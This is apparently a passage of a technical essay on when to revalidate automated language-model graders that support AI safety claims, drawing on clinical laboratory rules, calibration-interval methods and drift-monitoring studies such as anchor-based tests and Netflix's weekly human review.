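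Some of the smaller laboratory rules apply surprisingly well to automated graders. The ban on mixing components from different lots corresponds to testing a grader's model and prompt together. The rule on shipments corresponds to rechecking a model snapshot when a different company serves it.

Laboratories also have to prove less when they buy an approved test than when they build one. Under section 493.1253, a laboratory that uses an approved test unchanged must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range. If it modifies the test or develops its own, it must establish the full set of performance figures itself. A commercial language model with a team's own rubric is closer to a test developed in-house. A manufacturer validates each reagent lot before a laboratory checks it with a handful of samples, but the model and rubric have had no equivalent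 validation.

The exemption by demonstration and the look-back rule both need adapting for graders, which differ from assays in several relevant ways. The next section covers how the exemption could work, and the look-back rule is discussed again under failed revalidations.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Control material can mislead because it is artificial. A frozen labelled set contains real outputs, but they go out of date when the graded system changes. A stable score on the set can then mislead in the same way as the stable controls in Nanjing.

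The substance an assay measures also stays the same. Creatinine is the same molecule in every patient and every year, but a new release of an AI system can produce kinds of violations that are new to the grader. The events listed in section 493.1255 all concern the laboratory's own reagents, equipment, controls and schedule. Other rules require normal ranges to suit the laboratory's patients, but a change in the patients doesn't trigger calibration verification. A team that copied the list would revalidate after changing its grader's model, but not after an update to the system being graded.

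Comparing reagent lots takes little work partly because the old lot serves as the reference, so the laboratory doesn't need to know the true concentration in each patient's blood. A team can likewise run its old and new graders on the same fresh outputs and see where they disagree. But it needs human labels to tell which grader is right, and violations that both graders miss will look like agreement.

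The small sample sizes don't carry over either, because each patient sample shows how far apart two lots are, while a yes-or-no verdict shows only whether two graders agree. If the old grader caught nine of ten violations and the new one catches eight, the team has learned almost nothing about the change in sensitivity. Johansen and colleagues say that EP26 is not for purely qualitative tests, though its principles can apply when a test measures on a continuous scale and then uses a cut-off. A grader that scores harm from 0 to 10 might qualify, but one that answers only "allowed" or "forbidden" would not.

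Doctors also catch errors that laboratories miss. SBS's *SA prostate kits 'not faulty'* reports that about 100 men in South Australia received false positive results for prostate cancer, and that the errors were discovered when a urologist ordered new tests for about 30 patients. The supplier, Siemens, denied that its kits were at fault. An output that a safety grader wrongly passes may never get a similar second check.

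Cervical smear screening may be the closest laboratory counterpart to a safety grader, because trained staff look for rare abnormal cells and the main danger is missing them. Section 493.1274 requires a qualified reviewer to re-examine at least 10% of the cases read as negative before the laboratory reports the results. These must include random cases and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cancer. If a patient is later found to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must also review that patient's available negative slides from the previous five years.

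The extra attention to high-risk patients matters because random review finds few missed cases. The earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.86, misses 14 of the 100 violations among 10,000 outputs. A reviewer who read a random 10% of the outputs it passed would find only one or two of those 14.

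## Deciding which changes require revalidation

An AI team may log dozens of changes in a quarter, but few justify a new round of human labelling. To decide which ones do, the team first works out the lowest grader sensitivity at which the safety claim still holds, then asks whether each change could plausibly push sensitivity below that level.

### The sensitivity a claim needs

When people confirm every flag, the calculation is a single division:

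minimum tolerable sensitivity = confirmed flags ÷ violations the claim allows

Suppose a developer claims fewer than 20 violations per 10,000 outputs, and people have confirmed 15.6 flags per 10,000, as in the filter example. The claim is true only if the grader's sensitivity is above 15.6 ÷ 20, or 0.78. Using the old figure of 0.86, the developer estimates about 18 violations, so the claim seems to hold. But it is false, because the true sensitivity is 0.65 and there are 24 violations per 10,000.

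Sampling error alone could account for the margin between 0.86 and 0.78. If the 0.86 came from catching 86 of 100 violations, its 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.91, so the claim had hardly any room for error even on the day of the validation. The lower end of the interval is the figure to compare with the minimum.

A less sensitive grader can support a looser claim. If the developer claimed only that there were fewer than 100 violations per 10,000, the same 15.6 flags would require a sensitivity of just 0.16, which almost any working grader would meet. When one grader supports several claims, how strictly to treat a change depends on the highest minimum sensitivity among them.

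The minimum sensitivity also changes with the number of confirmed flags. If that number rises to 18, the minimum becomes 0.90, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.86 no longer supports the claim even though nobody has changed it. A fall in the number is more misleading. If there are still 24 violations but sensitivity drops from 0.65 to 0.50, people confirm 12 flags and the minimum falls to 0.60. A team that still believes sensitivity is 0.86 would think its margin had grown from 0.08 to 0.26, when in fact the grader had become worse. Fewer flags therefore don't justify relaxing the checks until someone has measured sensitivity again.

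Without human confirmation, specificity enters the formula too:

minimum tolerable sensitivity = (1 − specificity) + (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ violation rate the claim allows

If the grader flags 25.6 outputs per 10,000 and its specificity is 0.999, about 10 of those flags are false alarms and the minimum sensitivity is again 0.78. But if specificity is 0.9995, only about 5 are false alarms and the other 20.6 are real violations, so the claim is false whatever the sensitivity. Few validations include enough acceptable outputs to distinguish a specificity of 0.999 from 0.9995, so a claim about rare violations should be based on flags that people have confirmed.

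### Which changes call for which response

A team can respond to a change by labelling a fresh sample, rerunning the frozen labelled set, or recording why neither is necessary. The table gives defaults for a grader that supports a safety claim. A grader that only sorts bug reports can have looser defaults, for the same reasons that banks check their less important models less strictly.

| Change | Fresh labelled sample | Rerun of the frozen set | Recorded reason alone |
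|---|---|---|---|
| Grader model | If the rerun shows a loss that threatens the claim | Always | Never |
| Grader prompt or rubric | If the rerun shows such a loss | Always | Never |
| Parser | If the rerun shows such a loss | Always, using saved replies | Never |
| System version | If the model, its tools or its reasoning budget changes | As an extra check on the grader | If the release changes nothing that affects outputs |
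| Fine-tune | Always | As an extra check on the grader | Never |
| System prompt | If the edit affects tone, format, tasks or refusals | As an extra check on the grader | If replies to stored prompts differ only in trivial details |
| Filter | By default | As a stopgap, without the outputs the filter blocks | If the filter acts only on outputs outside the claim |
| New language or user group | Always, from the new group | No use | If the claim excludes the group |
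| Policy or labelling guide | If the new rule covers outputs that the frozen set lacks | After relabelling the affected outputs | If relabelling a sample changes no labels |

Any change to the grader itself should always lead to a rerun of the validation on stored outputs, because a rerun takes little time and money and the risk is large. RAND found that its best grader used several orders of magnitude less time and money than non-expert human graders. Sunkavalli and Zhang found large shifts from a minor version update and from rewording alone, so even edits that look cosmetic should lead to a rerun. The rerun is sufficient only if the stored outputs still resemble what the system produces.

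Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a parser change requires revalidation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering evaluations so that a major version marks a significant design change and a patch marks a bug fix. A parser repair would count as a patch, the smallest category, even though a single parser bug can cause a grader to mark every wrong answer as correct.

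A new or fine-tuned model calls for fresh labels because stored outputs can't reveal how the grader handles new ones, as Fiedler's biology results showed. The evidence on fine-tunes is indirect, but fine-tuning may make the grader less sensitive, and rerunning the grader on stored outputs would never detect that.

The system's behaviour may also change while its version number stays the same. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, written for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its examples of material changes to a model include further training, additional tools and more computing power per answer. Any of these could alter the outputs a grader receives, so the table treats new tools and a larger reasoning budget like a new model.

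Changes to system prompts are harder to classify because many are trivial, but even a well-meant edit can make a model worse at some tasks. *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (2026) replaced task-specific prompts for Llama 3 8B with a generic "improved" template. The model's pass rate fell from 100% to 90% on extracting information and from 93.3% to 80% on following rules for answering from documents, though it got better at following instructions. The test suites were small, and the experiment measured the model's outputs, not a grader's accuracy. Still, a team should compare the replies to a few hundred stored prompts before and after an edit. It should also run the old version twice to see how many replies differ by chance.

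Running a new filter over the frozen set is only a stopgap, because it can't show how users or agents react to being blocked. The frozen set contains no relevant outputs for a new language.

A revised policy makes some stored labels out of date, but the line between acceptable and forbidden outputs can also move without an official revision. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a consultant's guide, describes building a grader for the software company Honeycomb. While reading the grader's critiques, the company's expert realised that he had been judging some borderline cases inconsistently. If labellers relabel some old items at each revalidation, the team can detect such a shift and should then treat it like a revision to the labelling guide.

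### Showing that a change is harmless

Graders can have an exemption from revalidation like the one US laboratories have for new reagents, but the Nanjing case suggests that the evidence for an exemption has to include current outputs as well as stored ones.

When the grader changes, the team can run the old and new versions on the same recent outputs and have people confirm the flags from both. Suppose that in 100,000 outputs the old grader finds 156 confirmed violations and the new one finds 142. The new grader is then 91% as sensitive as the old one (142 ÷ 156), whatever the old one's sensitivity is. Most of the flags will overlap, so the comparison adds little human work.

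If the old grader's sensitivity is still 0.86, the new one's is about 0.78. The minimum also has to be recalculated from the new count, which lowers it to 14.2 ÷ 20, or 0.71. The margin is about 0.07, nearly the same as before, so this switch doesn't threaten the claim. But the method measures only the change in sensitivity. If 0.86 is out of date because the system has changed, 0.78 is wrong too.

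When the graded system changes, its new outputs have no labels. The team can avoid labelling them only by showing that they barely differ from the old ones, which is realistic after correcting a phone number but not after switching to a new model.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a team accepts any release that lowers sensitivity by less than 0.03 compared with the previous release. Five releases that each lower it by 0.02 all pass, and sensitivity falls from 0.86 to 0.76. If people still confirm 15.6 flags per 10,000, there are about 20.5 violations per 10,000 and the claim is false. If the team had compared each release with the last validated state, it would have seen a loss of 0.04 at the second release, more than the rule allows. Individual drops of this size are also hard to detect. In a frozen set with 100 violations, a drop of 0.02 is two verdicts, and repeat runs of the same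 grader can differ by more than that.

The EU Code follows the same principle for AI models. A developer can skip some of the work, such as an external evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But the reference model must itself have gone through the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code's publication. So if a developer skipped work on model B by comparing it with model A, the developer can't use B as the reference for model C.

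At each release, the team compares every entry in the grader's validation record with the current state, including the grader, the system prompt, the filters and the source of inputs. This can also save work, because a reversed edit no longer appears as a difference. The team needs to keep the old grader's verdicts on the frozen set, because the provider may have retired the old model by the time of the comparison.

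The team can add up losses measured on the frozen set, but it has no measured loss for system changes it decided not to test. Several untested changes may matter together even if each seemed harmless. Limiting how many changes the team can leave untested, or for how long, is crude but prevents them from accumulating indefinitely.

### Who may waive a trigger

The engineer who made a change usually knows best what it affects, but also wants to release it. The engineer can propose skipping revalidation, but someone who isn't responsible for the release date should decide, in line with the OCC's advice to banks.

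The EU Code's division of responsibilities would suit waivers for grader checks, although the Code doesn't discuss them. It separates the managers who own a risk from those who monitor how it is managed and those who provide assurance to the board. One way to meet its requirements is to give the monitoring role to an executive who isn't responsible for research or product development. Small companies can give that role to one member of their management. A team with nobody independent could send its waivers to an outside auditor, or at least publish them with the claim.

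A useful waiver states which trigger it covers, what has changed since the last validated state, what evidence shows the change is harmless, and how far the grader's sensitivity exceeds the tolerable minimum. It also needs an end date, for the same reason that unfinished validations should have a timeline under the 2011 bank guidance. Writing only "minor change, low risk" isn't enough, because nobody can check that claim later.

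Some triggers shouldn't be open to waiver. Rerunning the frozen set takes too little effort to be worth skipping, and a grader whose sensitivity interval already extends below the minimum has no margin for a further drop. A waiver also depends on the validation behind it, so if a team discovers that its last validation was wrong, every waiver based on it should lapse. The EU Code has a similar rule for reference models. If one loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

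### Weekly releases

A team with weekly releases could object that it doesn't have time for all this. Suppose a full revalidation takes 75 hours of expert labelling. Repeating it for each of 13 releases in a quarter would take 975 hours, and the results for one release might arrive after the next had replaced it. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, which is also longer than the week between releases.

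Following the table takes much less work than that. Many weekly releases change the interface, fix bugs or add features that don't affect the model's outputs, and changes to the grader usually need only computing time. If three of the 13 releases require fresh labels, the work falls to 225 hours. The team can reduce it further by releasing changes together, such as a new model, system prompt and filter, so that one sample covers them all.

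The EU Code also distinguishes light checks from full ones. Developers run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, based for example on time, training progress or user access. They carry out the full assessment before a model's release and again when there is reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, without repeating any parts that are still appropriate. If a deliberate change prompts the new assessment, they must finish it before releasing the change.

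The objection is stronger for a company that actually retrains its system every week. It could label a small number of outputs continuously, as Pinterest does, but it would need to assume that the grader's sensitivity is similar across the releases it combines. Otherwise it can limit its claim to the last validated version, or make a looser claim that needs less sensitivity. If none of these is acceptable, the company can still release every week, but it lacks the evidence to claim that fewer than 20 outputs in 10,000 break the rules.

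### What practice and current rules ask for

At least one large company has tied grader checks to releases. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a set of language models that recommend products on the Chinese shopping app Taobao. A grader helps select their training data and assess their outputs. The RecGPT team argues that a fixed grader becomes outdated as users' behaviour, the products and the company's standards change, so at each major version update, experts label recent outputs and the team compares these labels with the grader's verdicts. If the grader has become substantially worse, the team fine-tunes it on the new labels.

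The report doesn't say how large a drop counts as substantial, and the choice of measure matters. On the task of inferring users' interests, fine-tuning raised the grader's accuracy from 68% to 77%. The reported precision and recall imply that the share of unacceptable outputs it caught rose from about 12% to about 61%, while the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly rejected rose from 2% to 14%. If a grader deteriorated by the same amount, a team that tracked only accuracy would see a 9-point drop and could miss a much larger drop in the share of unacceptable outputs caught. Checking only at major versions also misses changes made between them, such as those to system prompts and filters.

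The consultant's guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, recommends repeating the expert review at regular intervals and "whenever something material changes", such as a model update. The consultant uses judgement to decide the timing and admits to not being "too scientific" about it. After the first two rounds, the reviews focus on cases similar to known errors, with some random sampling. This is a good way to find faults, but it gives a biased estimate of sensitivity unless the team corrects for how it chose the cases.

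Official guidance is less specific about graders than about the models they assess. The EU Code requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but its appendix on evaluations contains no rule on rechecking a grader. The closest provision requires developers to update a model's risk report if something suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate. Finding that a grader's sensitivity was 0.65 instead of 0.86 could qualify, but someone would first have to recheck the grader. The Code also covers few companies. The *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, which its drafting chairs issued on the day the European Commission published the Code, assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

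A guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating graders against human judgements, carrying out periodic human review, checking graders for bias, and using the same grader and rubric for all the models in a comparison. It doesn't specify how often to repeat the human check or which changes should prompt one. The guide is mostly about measuring capabilities and doesn't cover tests of safeguards.

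That guide builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until 31 March 2026. The announcement describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results, but doesn't mention rechecking graders.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has contributed a method for checking graders, but not a rule for when to check them. Its *LLM judges on trial* introduces the statistical framework from *Skewed Score*, which can assess a grader's reliability while answering an evaluation's main question. This could make revalidation cheaper, because the same human labels might serve both purposes. *Skewed Score* warns that a grader's biases may depend on the type of response, the scoring method and the subject, all of which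 can change between releases.

### One quarter's change log

Suppose a retailer claims that its chatbot breaks the company's rules in fewer than 20 of every 10,000 replies. The grader's sensitivity was 0.90 at the last validation. People confirm 14.4 flags per 10,000 replies, which implies 16 violations at that sensitivity. The minimum tolerable sensitivity is 0.72, because the same number of confirmed flags would then imply 20 violations. The grader caught 180 of the 200 violations in the frozen set at the last validation. The team has decided to collect fresh labels if the total loss in violations caught since then exceeds 10.

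| Week | Change | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spelling correction in the grader's prompt | Rerun | Grader catches 179 of 200 |
| 2 | New phone number in the chatbot's system prompt | Recorded reason | Replies to 300 stored questions differ only in the number, apart from normal variation |
| 4 | Extra example in the grader's prompt | Rerun | Grader catches 174 of 200 |
| 5 | Replacement of the grader's retired model | Rerun | Grader catches 168 of 200, so fresh labels are due |
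| 6 | New chatbot model | Fresh labels | Sensitivity is 0.80 |
| 8 | Parser update | Rerun on saved replies | No verdict changes |
| 9 | Launch in Portuguese | Fresh labels in Portuguese | Sensitivity is 0.66 |
| 11 | Filter for payment card numbers | Waiver, after a rerun with the filter | Sensitivity is about 0.68, with a minimum of 0.45 |
| 12 | New rule against guaranteeing delivery dates | Relabelling, then fresh labels | One sample covers the rule and the filter |

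No single grader change in the first five weeks reduced the number of violations caught by more than six. By week 5, however, the grader catches 12 fewer than it did at the last validation, which exceeds the team's limit. A new chatbot model is due the following week, so the team treats the grader's results as provisional until then, when it labels one sample of the new model's replies, graded by the new grader.

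That sample gives a sensitivity of 0.80, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.85. People still confirm 14.4 flags per 10,000, so the estimated number of violations rises from 16 to 18 per 10,000. The claim still holds because even the lower end of the interval is above 0.72. The newly labelled replies become the frozen set, and later changes are counted from this validation.

In Portuguese, people confirm 14 flags per 10,000 replies. At a sensitivity of 0.66, this implies about 21 violations, so the claim fails for that language. The average across both languages would still be about 18, because Portuguese accounts for only a tenth of the traffic. The team limits the claim to English rather than publish that average, which Portuguese speakers would reasonably take to describe the service they get.

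After the new filter starts in week 11, confirmed flags in English fall to 9 per 10,000, which lowers the minimum sensitivity to 0.45. As a further check, the team runs the filter over the frozen set, removes the blocked replies and finds a sensitivity of about 0.68 on the rest. Sensitivity would have to fall by another third before the claim failed, so the head of risk, who has no part in product releases, lets the team postpone fresh labels until the end of the next quarter.

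The rule on delivery dates ends that waiver after a week. Reviewers recheck the stored replies that mention delivery and change 14 labels from acceptable to violation. Fourteen examples are too few to measure how well the grader detects the new kind of violation, and the earlier counts of confirmed flags didn't include that kind. The team therefore labels a new sample of current replies, all of which have passed through the filter.

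## Setting the interval and watching for drift between revalidations

A change log triggers a revalidation only if somebody records the change. A provider can alter how it serves a grader's model without telling anyone, and customers can start asking for different things without anyone logging it. Scheduled revalidations cover these cases because the team has to label a fresh sample on a set date, even if nothing seems to have changed.

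Other fields offer little help in choosing when to revalidate. US clinical laboratories have the same six-month limit for most assays, and US bank regulators dropped their yearly review in 2026. A team can instead calculate an interval from how often unnoticed shifts happen and how much damage they do.

### An interval from a reliability target

Let λ be the average number of unnoticed shifts per month, counting only those large enough to make the validation record unfit for the claim it supports. If shifts arrive at random and at a constant rate, the probability that none arrives within T months is e^(−λT). The team chooses R, the probability it wants that the record is still good when the next revalidation is due, and solves for T:

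T = −ln(R) ÷ λ

With λ = 0.05 (one shift every 20 months on average) and R = 0.9, the interval is 0.105 ÷ 0.05 = 2.1 months. R is the probability that the record is still good on the last day of the interval, when the risk is highest. Averaged over the whole interval, that probability is about 95%.

The formula comes from scheduling calibrations of test equipment, where engineers often choose higher targets. NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019) sets a target of 99% for components that contribute more than a quarter of a measurement's uncertainty, and 95% for less important ones. At λ = 0.05, a grader would need revalidation every six days to meet the 99% target and every month to meet the 95% target. Few teams could label a full sample every six days, so a 99% target is realistic only if shifts are much rarer.

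### Estimating the rate of shifts

Nobody sees an unannounced shift happen. A revalidation shows only whether one has happened since the last check. Calibration records have the same gap, and Jackson and Castrup, in *Reliability Analysis Methods for Calibration Intervals*, give a simple estimate that works without the dates of failure:

λ = −ln(passes ÷ checks) ÷ average interval

In Jackson and Castrup's example, 13 of 15 instruments passed after an average of 4.1 months, so λ is about 0.035 a month. For a reliability target of 85%, the interval is 4.7 months. They give 90% confidence limits of 3.5 and 6.3 months, but these are much too narrow because their formula for the standard error divides by the number of checks once too often. Without that error, the limits are about 1.5 and 15 months, which are so far apart because only two instruments failed.

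A team with several graders can pool their histories if it believes the graders shift at similar rates. If it has revalidated seven graders three times each, two months apart, and 19 of the 21 checks passed, λ is 0.05. With R = 0.9, the interval is again 2.1 months, but the plausible range runs from three weeks to almost seven months.

The count should include only scheduled revalidations. Revalidations that followed a logged change or an alarm fail more often, and they concern shifts somebody had already noticed. A check with too few labels also distorts the estimate, because it can miss a real shift or fail a grader that hasn't changed.

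If every check has passed, the formula gives a λ of zero and an infinite interval. Ten passes at two-month intervals make 20 months without a failure, but a λ as high as 0.15 would produce such a run 5% of the time. At that rate, the interval for R = 0.9 would be three weeks. A team with no history has to guess λ and should start with a short interval.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Unnoticed shifts may cluster around a provider's upgrades or a retailer's holiday season, and a team that knows when to expect them can schedule extra checks. Gradual drift doesn't fit the formula either, because it makes a failure unlikely just after a revalidation and more likely later.

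### An interval from costs

A second method weighs the price of revalidating against the price of relying on a wrong record. If a revalidation costs C, doing one every T months costs C ÷ T a month. A shift that arrives at a random point in the interval goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 months on average. If it costs L for each month that it goes unnoticed, the expected loss is λ × L × T ÷ 2 a month. The sum of the two costs is lowest when they are equal, which gives:

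T = √(2C ÷ (λL))

Suppose a revalidation takes 75 hours of expert labelling at $80 an hour, or $6,000, and an unnoticed shift costs $40,000 a month. With λ = 0.05, the best interval is √6 months, or about 2.4 months.

| Interval | Revalidation, per month | Expected loss, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| 2 months | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 2.4 months | $2,500 | $2,400 | $4,900 |
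| 3 months | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 6 months | $1,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |

The total hardly changes as the interval goes from two to three months, so a rough estimate of λ is enough here. If the true λ were four times as high, the best interval would be half as long, whereas the reliability formula would make it a quarter as long.

The calculation assumes that the next revalidation always finds the shift, that the loss is steady until then, and that two shifts rarely fall in the same interval. L is the hardest figure to estimate. A company can price wasted engineering time, but a false safety claim may harm people outside the company, and the company can easily understate their losses. For such claims, a published reliability target is easier to defend. A team that calculates both intervals can use the shorter one, which is 2.1 months in this example.

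### Lengthening and shortening the interval

The first interval is based on a guess, so the team should revise it as results come in. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publish joint guidance on adjusting calibration intervals for measuring instruments, numbered ILAC-G24 and OIML D 10. Its simplest method is a "staircase". *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007) lengthens the next interval if the instrument's error is within, for example, 80% of the maximum permissible error, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. The current edition, *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), instead shortens the interval whenever the error is outside the chosen percentage.

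For a grader, the permissible error is the amount of sensitivity it can lose before the claim fails. The retailer's grader started at 0.90 with a minimum of 0.72, so it could lose 0.18. Under the 2007 rule, a new result above about 0.76, meaning a loss of less than 80% of that amount (0.144), would lengthen the revalidation interval, and a result below 0.72 would shorten it. In week 6 the retailer measured 0.80, with a lower confidence limit of 0.74. A cautious team would use the lower figure and leave the revalidation interval unchanged, or shorten it under the 2022 rule.

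The guidance leaves the size of each step to the laboratory. It is reasonable to lengthen the interval by a quarter after a good result and halve it after a failure, since checking too late usually does more harm than checking too early. The interval should also have an upper limit. ILAC and OIML warn against extremely long intervals, because a failure at the end of one could force a laboratory to withdraw a very large number of results.

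ILAC and OIML also advise calibrating new equipment more often until its behaviour is known. A grader's good record on one AI system is weak evidence about how it will perform on the next, so a team that replaces the AI system should return to the starting interval for revalidating the grader.

The rule for changing the interval needs to be written down before the results arrive. NIST accepts a yearly calibration that a laboratory may extend on documented evidence, up to a stated maximum of five years, but not a schedule that says only "as needed". It lists lack of funding and loss of competent staff among the inadequate reasons for changing an interval, and an AI team whose labelling budget has run out could be tempted to use either.

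### Signals that bring the date forward

Evidence of a shift can appear before the next scheduled revalidation. An unexplained change in the flagged rate is a reason to revalidate early. So are a rise in the share of flags that reviewers overturn, a rise in the share of replies that the parser can't read, and a cluster of complaints about outputs that the grader passed.

ILAC and OIML describe a more systematic version for instruments, in which staff test a few critical properties every day with a portable device, or "black box". An instrument that fails the test goes back for a full calibration. Both organizations rate the method as highly reliable and easy to apply, but warn that an instrument can fail in a way the black box doesn't measure.

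Li designed a daily check of this kind for graders. It uses a frozen set of human-scored items, which Li calls anchors. The current grader rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for instance after every five new outputs. The monitor records the gap between the grader's score and the human one and compares it with the average gap at the start.

### Why repeated testing needs a special test

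According to Li, teams commonly compare recent gaps with the starting value using an ordinary z-test at the 5% level, and repeat the test whenever a new score arrives. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each repetition adds another chance. In Li's experiments, the method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. It would take 27 independent tests to produce that rate; the method ran many more, but on overlapping data. The z-test is sound if a team runs it once, on a date fixed in advance.

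Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each anchor score, stakes some of it on the gap having moved in a particular direction. For a bet that the grader has become harsher, the rule is:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + b × (starting gap − current gap))

Here b is the size of the bet, and the gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the grader hasn't changed, the current gap equals the starting gap on average, so the bets are fair and wealth doesn't grow on average. The probability that wealth ever grows from 1 to 100 is then at most 1%, no matter how long the betting continues or how often anyone checks. If the grader has become harsher, wealth grows. With b = 1 and a steady fall of 0.1 in the gap, it grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 at the 49th.

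Li ran ten of these games at once, two for each of five scoring criteria, one in each direction, and raised an alarm when any of them reached 100. The total probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, and in the experiments it was 3%.

### Grader or system?

A second test of the same type watches the scores of new outputs for a fall. An alarm from this test could mean that the AI system has become worse or that the grader has become harsher, so Li combines the two tests in one rule:

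| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither test | No drift |
| Anchor test, either alone, before the system test or within a set number of outputs after it | The grader changed |
| System test, with no anchor alarm within that number of outputs | The system changed |

If both the grader and the system have changed, the verdict is that the grader changed, because a changed grader's scores can't establish whether the system is worse. The team has to resolve the problem with the grader before assessing the system.

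Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. The items came from two collections with human ratings, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every five items, the monitor attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Li lists the rate for chatbot answers as 97% when comparing the monitor with other detectors, so two of those 60 alarms probably came before the change. The monitor typically took about 500 items to detect the change. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every 20 items, it caught the change in 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

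Li never attributed this change to the system, partly because the new grader was more lenient and the system test reacts only to falling scores. A stricter prompt was a harder test because it made an unchanged system look worse. When the rule waited 50 items for an anchor alarm, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. When it waited 300 items, it made this error in 10 runs on chatbot answers and in none on summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect. The longer wait also delays the report when the system really is at fault.

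Using too few anchors can produce a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a missed alarm because an engineer who trusts it would roll back a product that has nothing wrong with it. With the sparse set of 50 anchors, the rule wrongly attributed a large artificial drop in the grader's scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

Running the monitor over a whole stream means rescoring anchors 240 times, which costs about 37 cents at Li's prices. The main expense is having people label the 200 anchors. This happens once, although Li recommends refreshing the labels periodically in case standards change.

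### What the anchors can't reveal

An anchor's score depends on the stored output, its stored label and the current grader. A new version of the AI system changes none of these, so an anchor alarm is either a false alarm or the result of a change in the grader. Li proves this and treats it as the method's main strength.

This is also a serious blind spot for revalidation, and it affects any rerun of a frozen labelled set. In the earlier filter example, the verdict would have been "no drift" even though sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.65. The anchors would have shown no change, and the system test relies on the grader's own scores, so it would have counted any subtle violation the grader passed as a good output.

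Li's monitor would also need a small change for graders that answer yes or no. If such a grader starts missing more violations and raising more false alarms, the two changes can cancel out in the average gap. Testing the anchors that are violations separately from the acceptable ones would avoid this.

A team can therefore bring the date forward after an anchor alarm, but it shouldn't postpone the date because there hasn't been one.

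### Weekly human review at Netflix

Each week, Netflix has people label about 300 current explanations of why it recommends a title, to check the grader that reviews these short texts. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. The sample includes some explanations that the grader approved at once, some that it approved after a revision and some that it rejected. It favours new titles, where unfamiliar problems are most likely to appear.

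At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The team measures how many bad explanations the grader rejected, how many good ones it passed, and how often it rejected a bad one for the right reason. The grader triggers an alert if it scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater on any of these measures, either in the whole sample or among new titles.

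The human comparison adjusts for difficulty, because raters disagree more in a hard week and the limit becomes looser, but this is a drawback for a safety claim. If three raters catch 96%, 88% and 80% of violations, their average is 88% and the standard deviation is 8 points, so a grader with a sensitivity of 73% triggers no alert, even though the claim in the filter example needed at least 78%. A safety team should use the minimum tolerable sensitivity as its limit, however much the raters disagree.

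No alert occurred during the five-week trial. The grader may have been stable, or the alert may be too insensitive to detect a real decline, and the trial can't show which. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that the retraining an alert is meant to start has never run in live use.

Reviewers found problems by reading the explanations even when there was no alert. Some explanations met every criterion but were still confusing, and others compared stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. The agreement scores might not have revealed either problem. When problems recurred, the team revised the labelling guidelines and then adjusted the grader to match.

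This takes far more work than anchors do. Rating 300 explanations three times each means 900 ratings a week, or 30 hours of work at two minutes per rating. Netflix also adds the weekly labels to the grader's tuning data, so they can't serve as held-out labels for the tuned version.

### Recalibrating on a schedule or after errors

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied drift that anchors miss, in which the grader stays fixed and the material changes. They tested whether software could keep a grader accurate by rewriting its prompt in response to human scores. The grader rated online shopping conversations from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. Each test stream had 500 conversation turns, and in the drift experiments the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214.

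The scheduled version rewrote the prompt up to six times, at growing intervals, with one rewrite due at turn 163 and the next at turn 265. Between the shift and turn 265, all 12 combinations of grader and rewriting method lost some of their advantage over the original prompt. In one set of streams, a method that rewrote only the scoring rubric had reduced the average error by 58% before the shift. Just after the shift, its error was 12% higher than with the original prompt, and by the end of the stream it was 25% lower. Frequent adjustment may have fitted the grader too closely to the old material, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

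Kleinkop and colleagues then tried rewriting the prompt whenever the average error over the latest human scores reached a limit. The most responsive setting used the last 20 scores and a limit of 0.4 points.

| Method | Average error, scheduled | Average error, most responsive trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric only | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Rewriting the whole prompt | 0.59 | 0.49 |

(Another table in the study gives 0.55 instead of 0.59.) Seven of the eight combinations of trigger and method did at least as well as the schedule. But the most responsive trigger could fire up to 25 times in a stream, compared with six scheduled rewrites, so the gain may come from more rewriting as much as from better timing.

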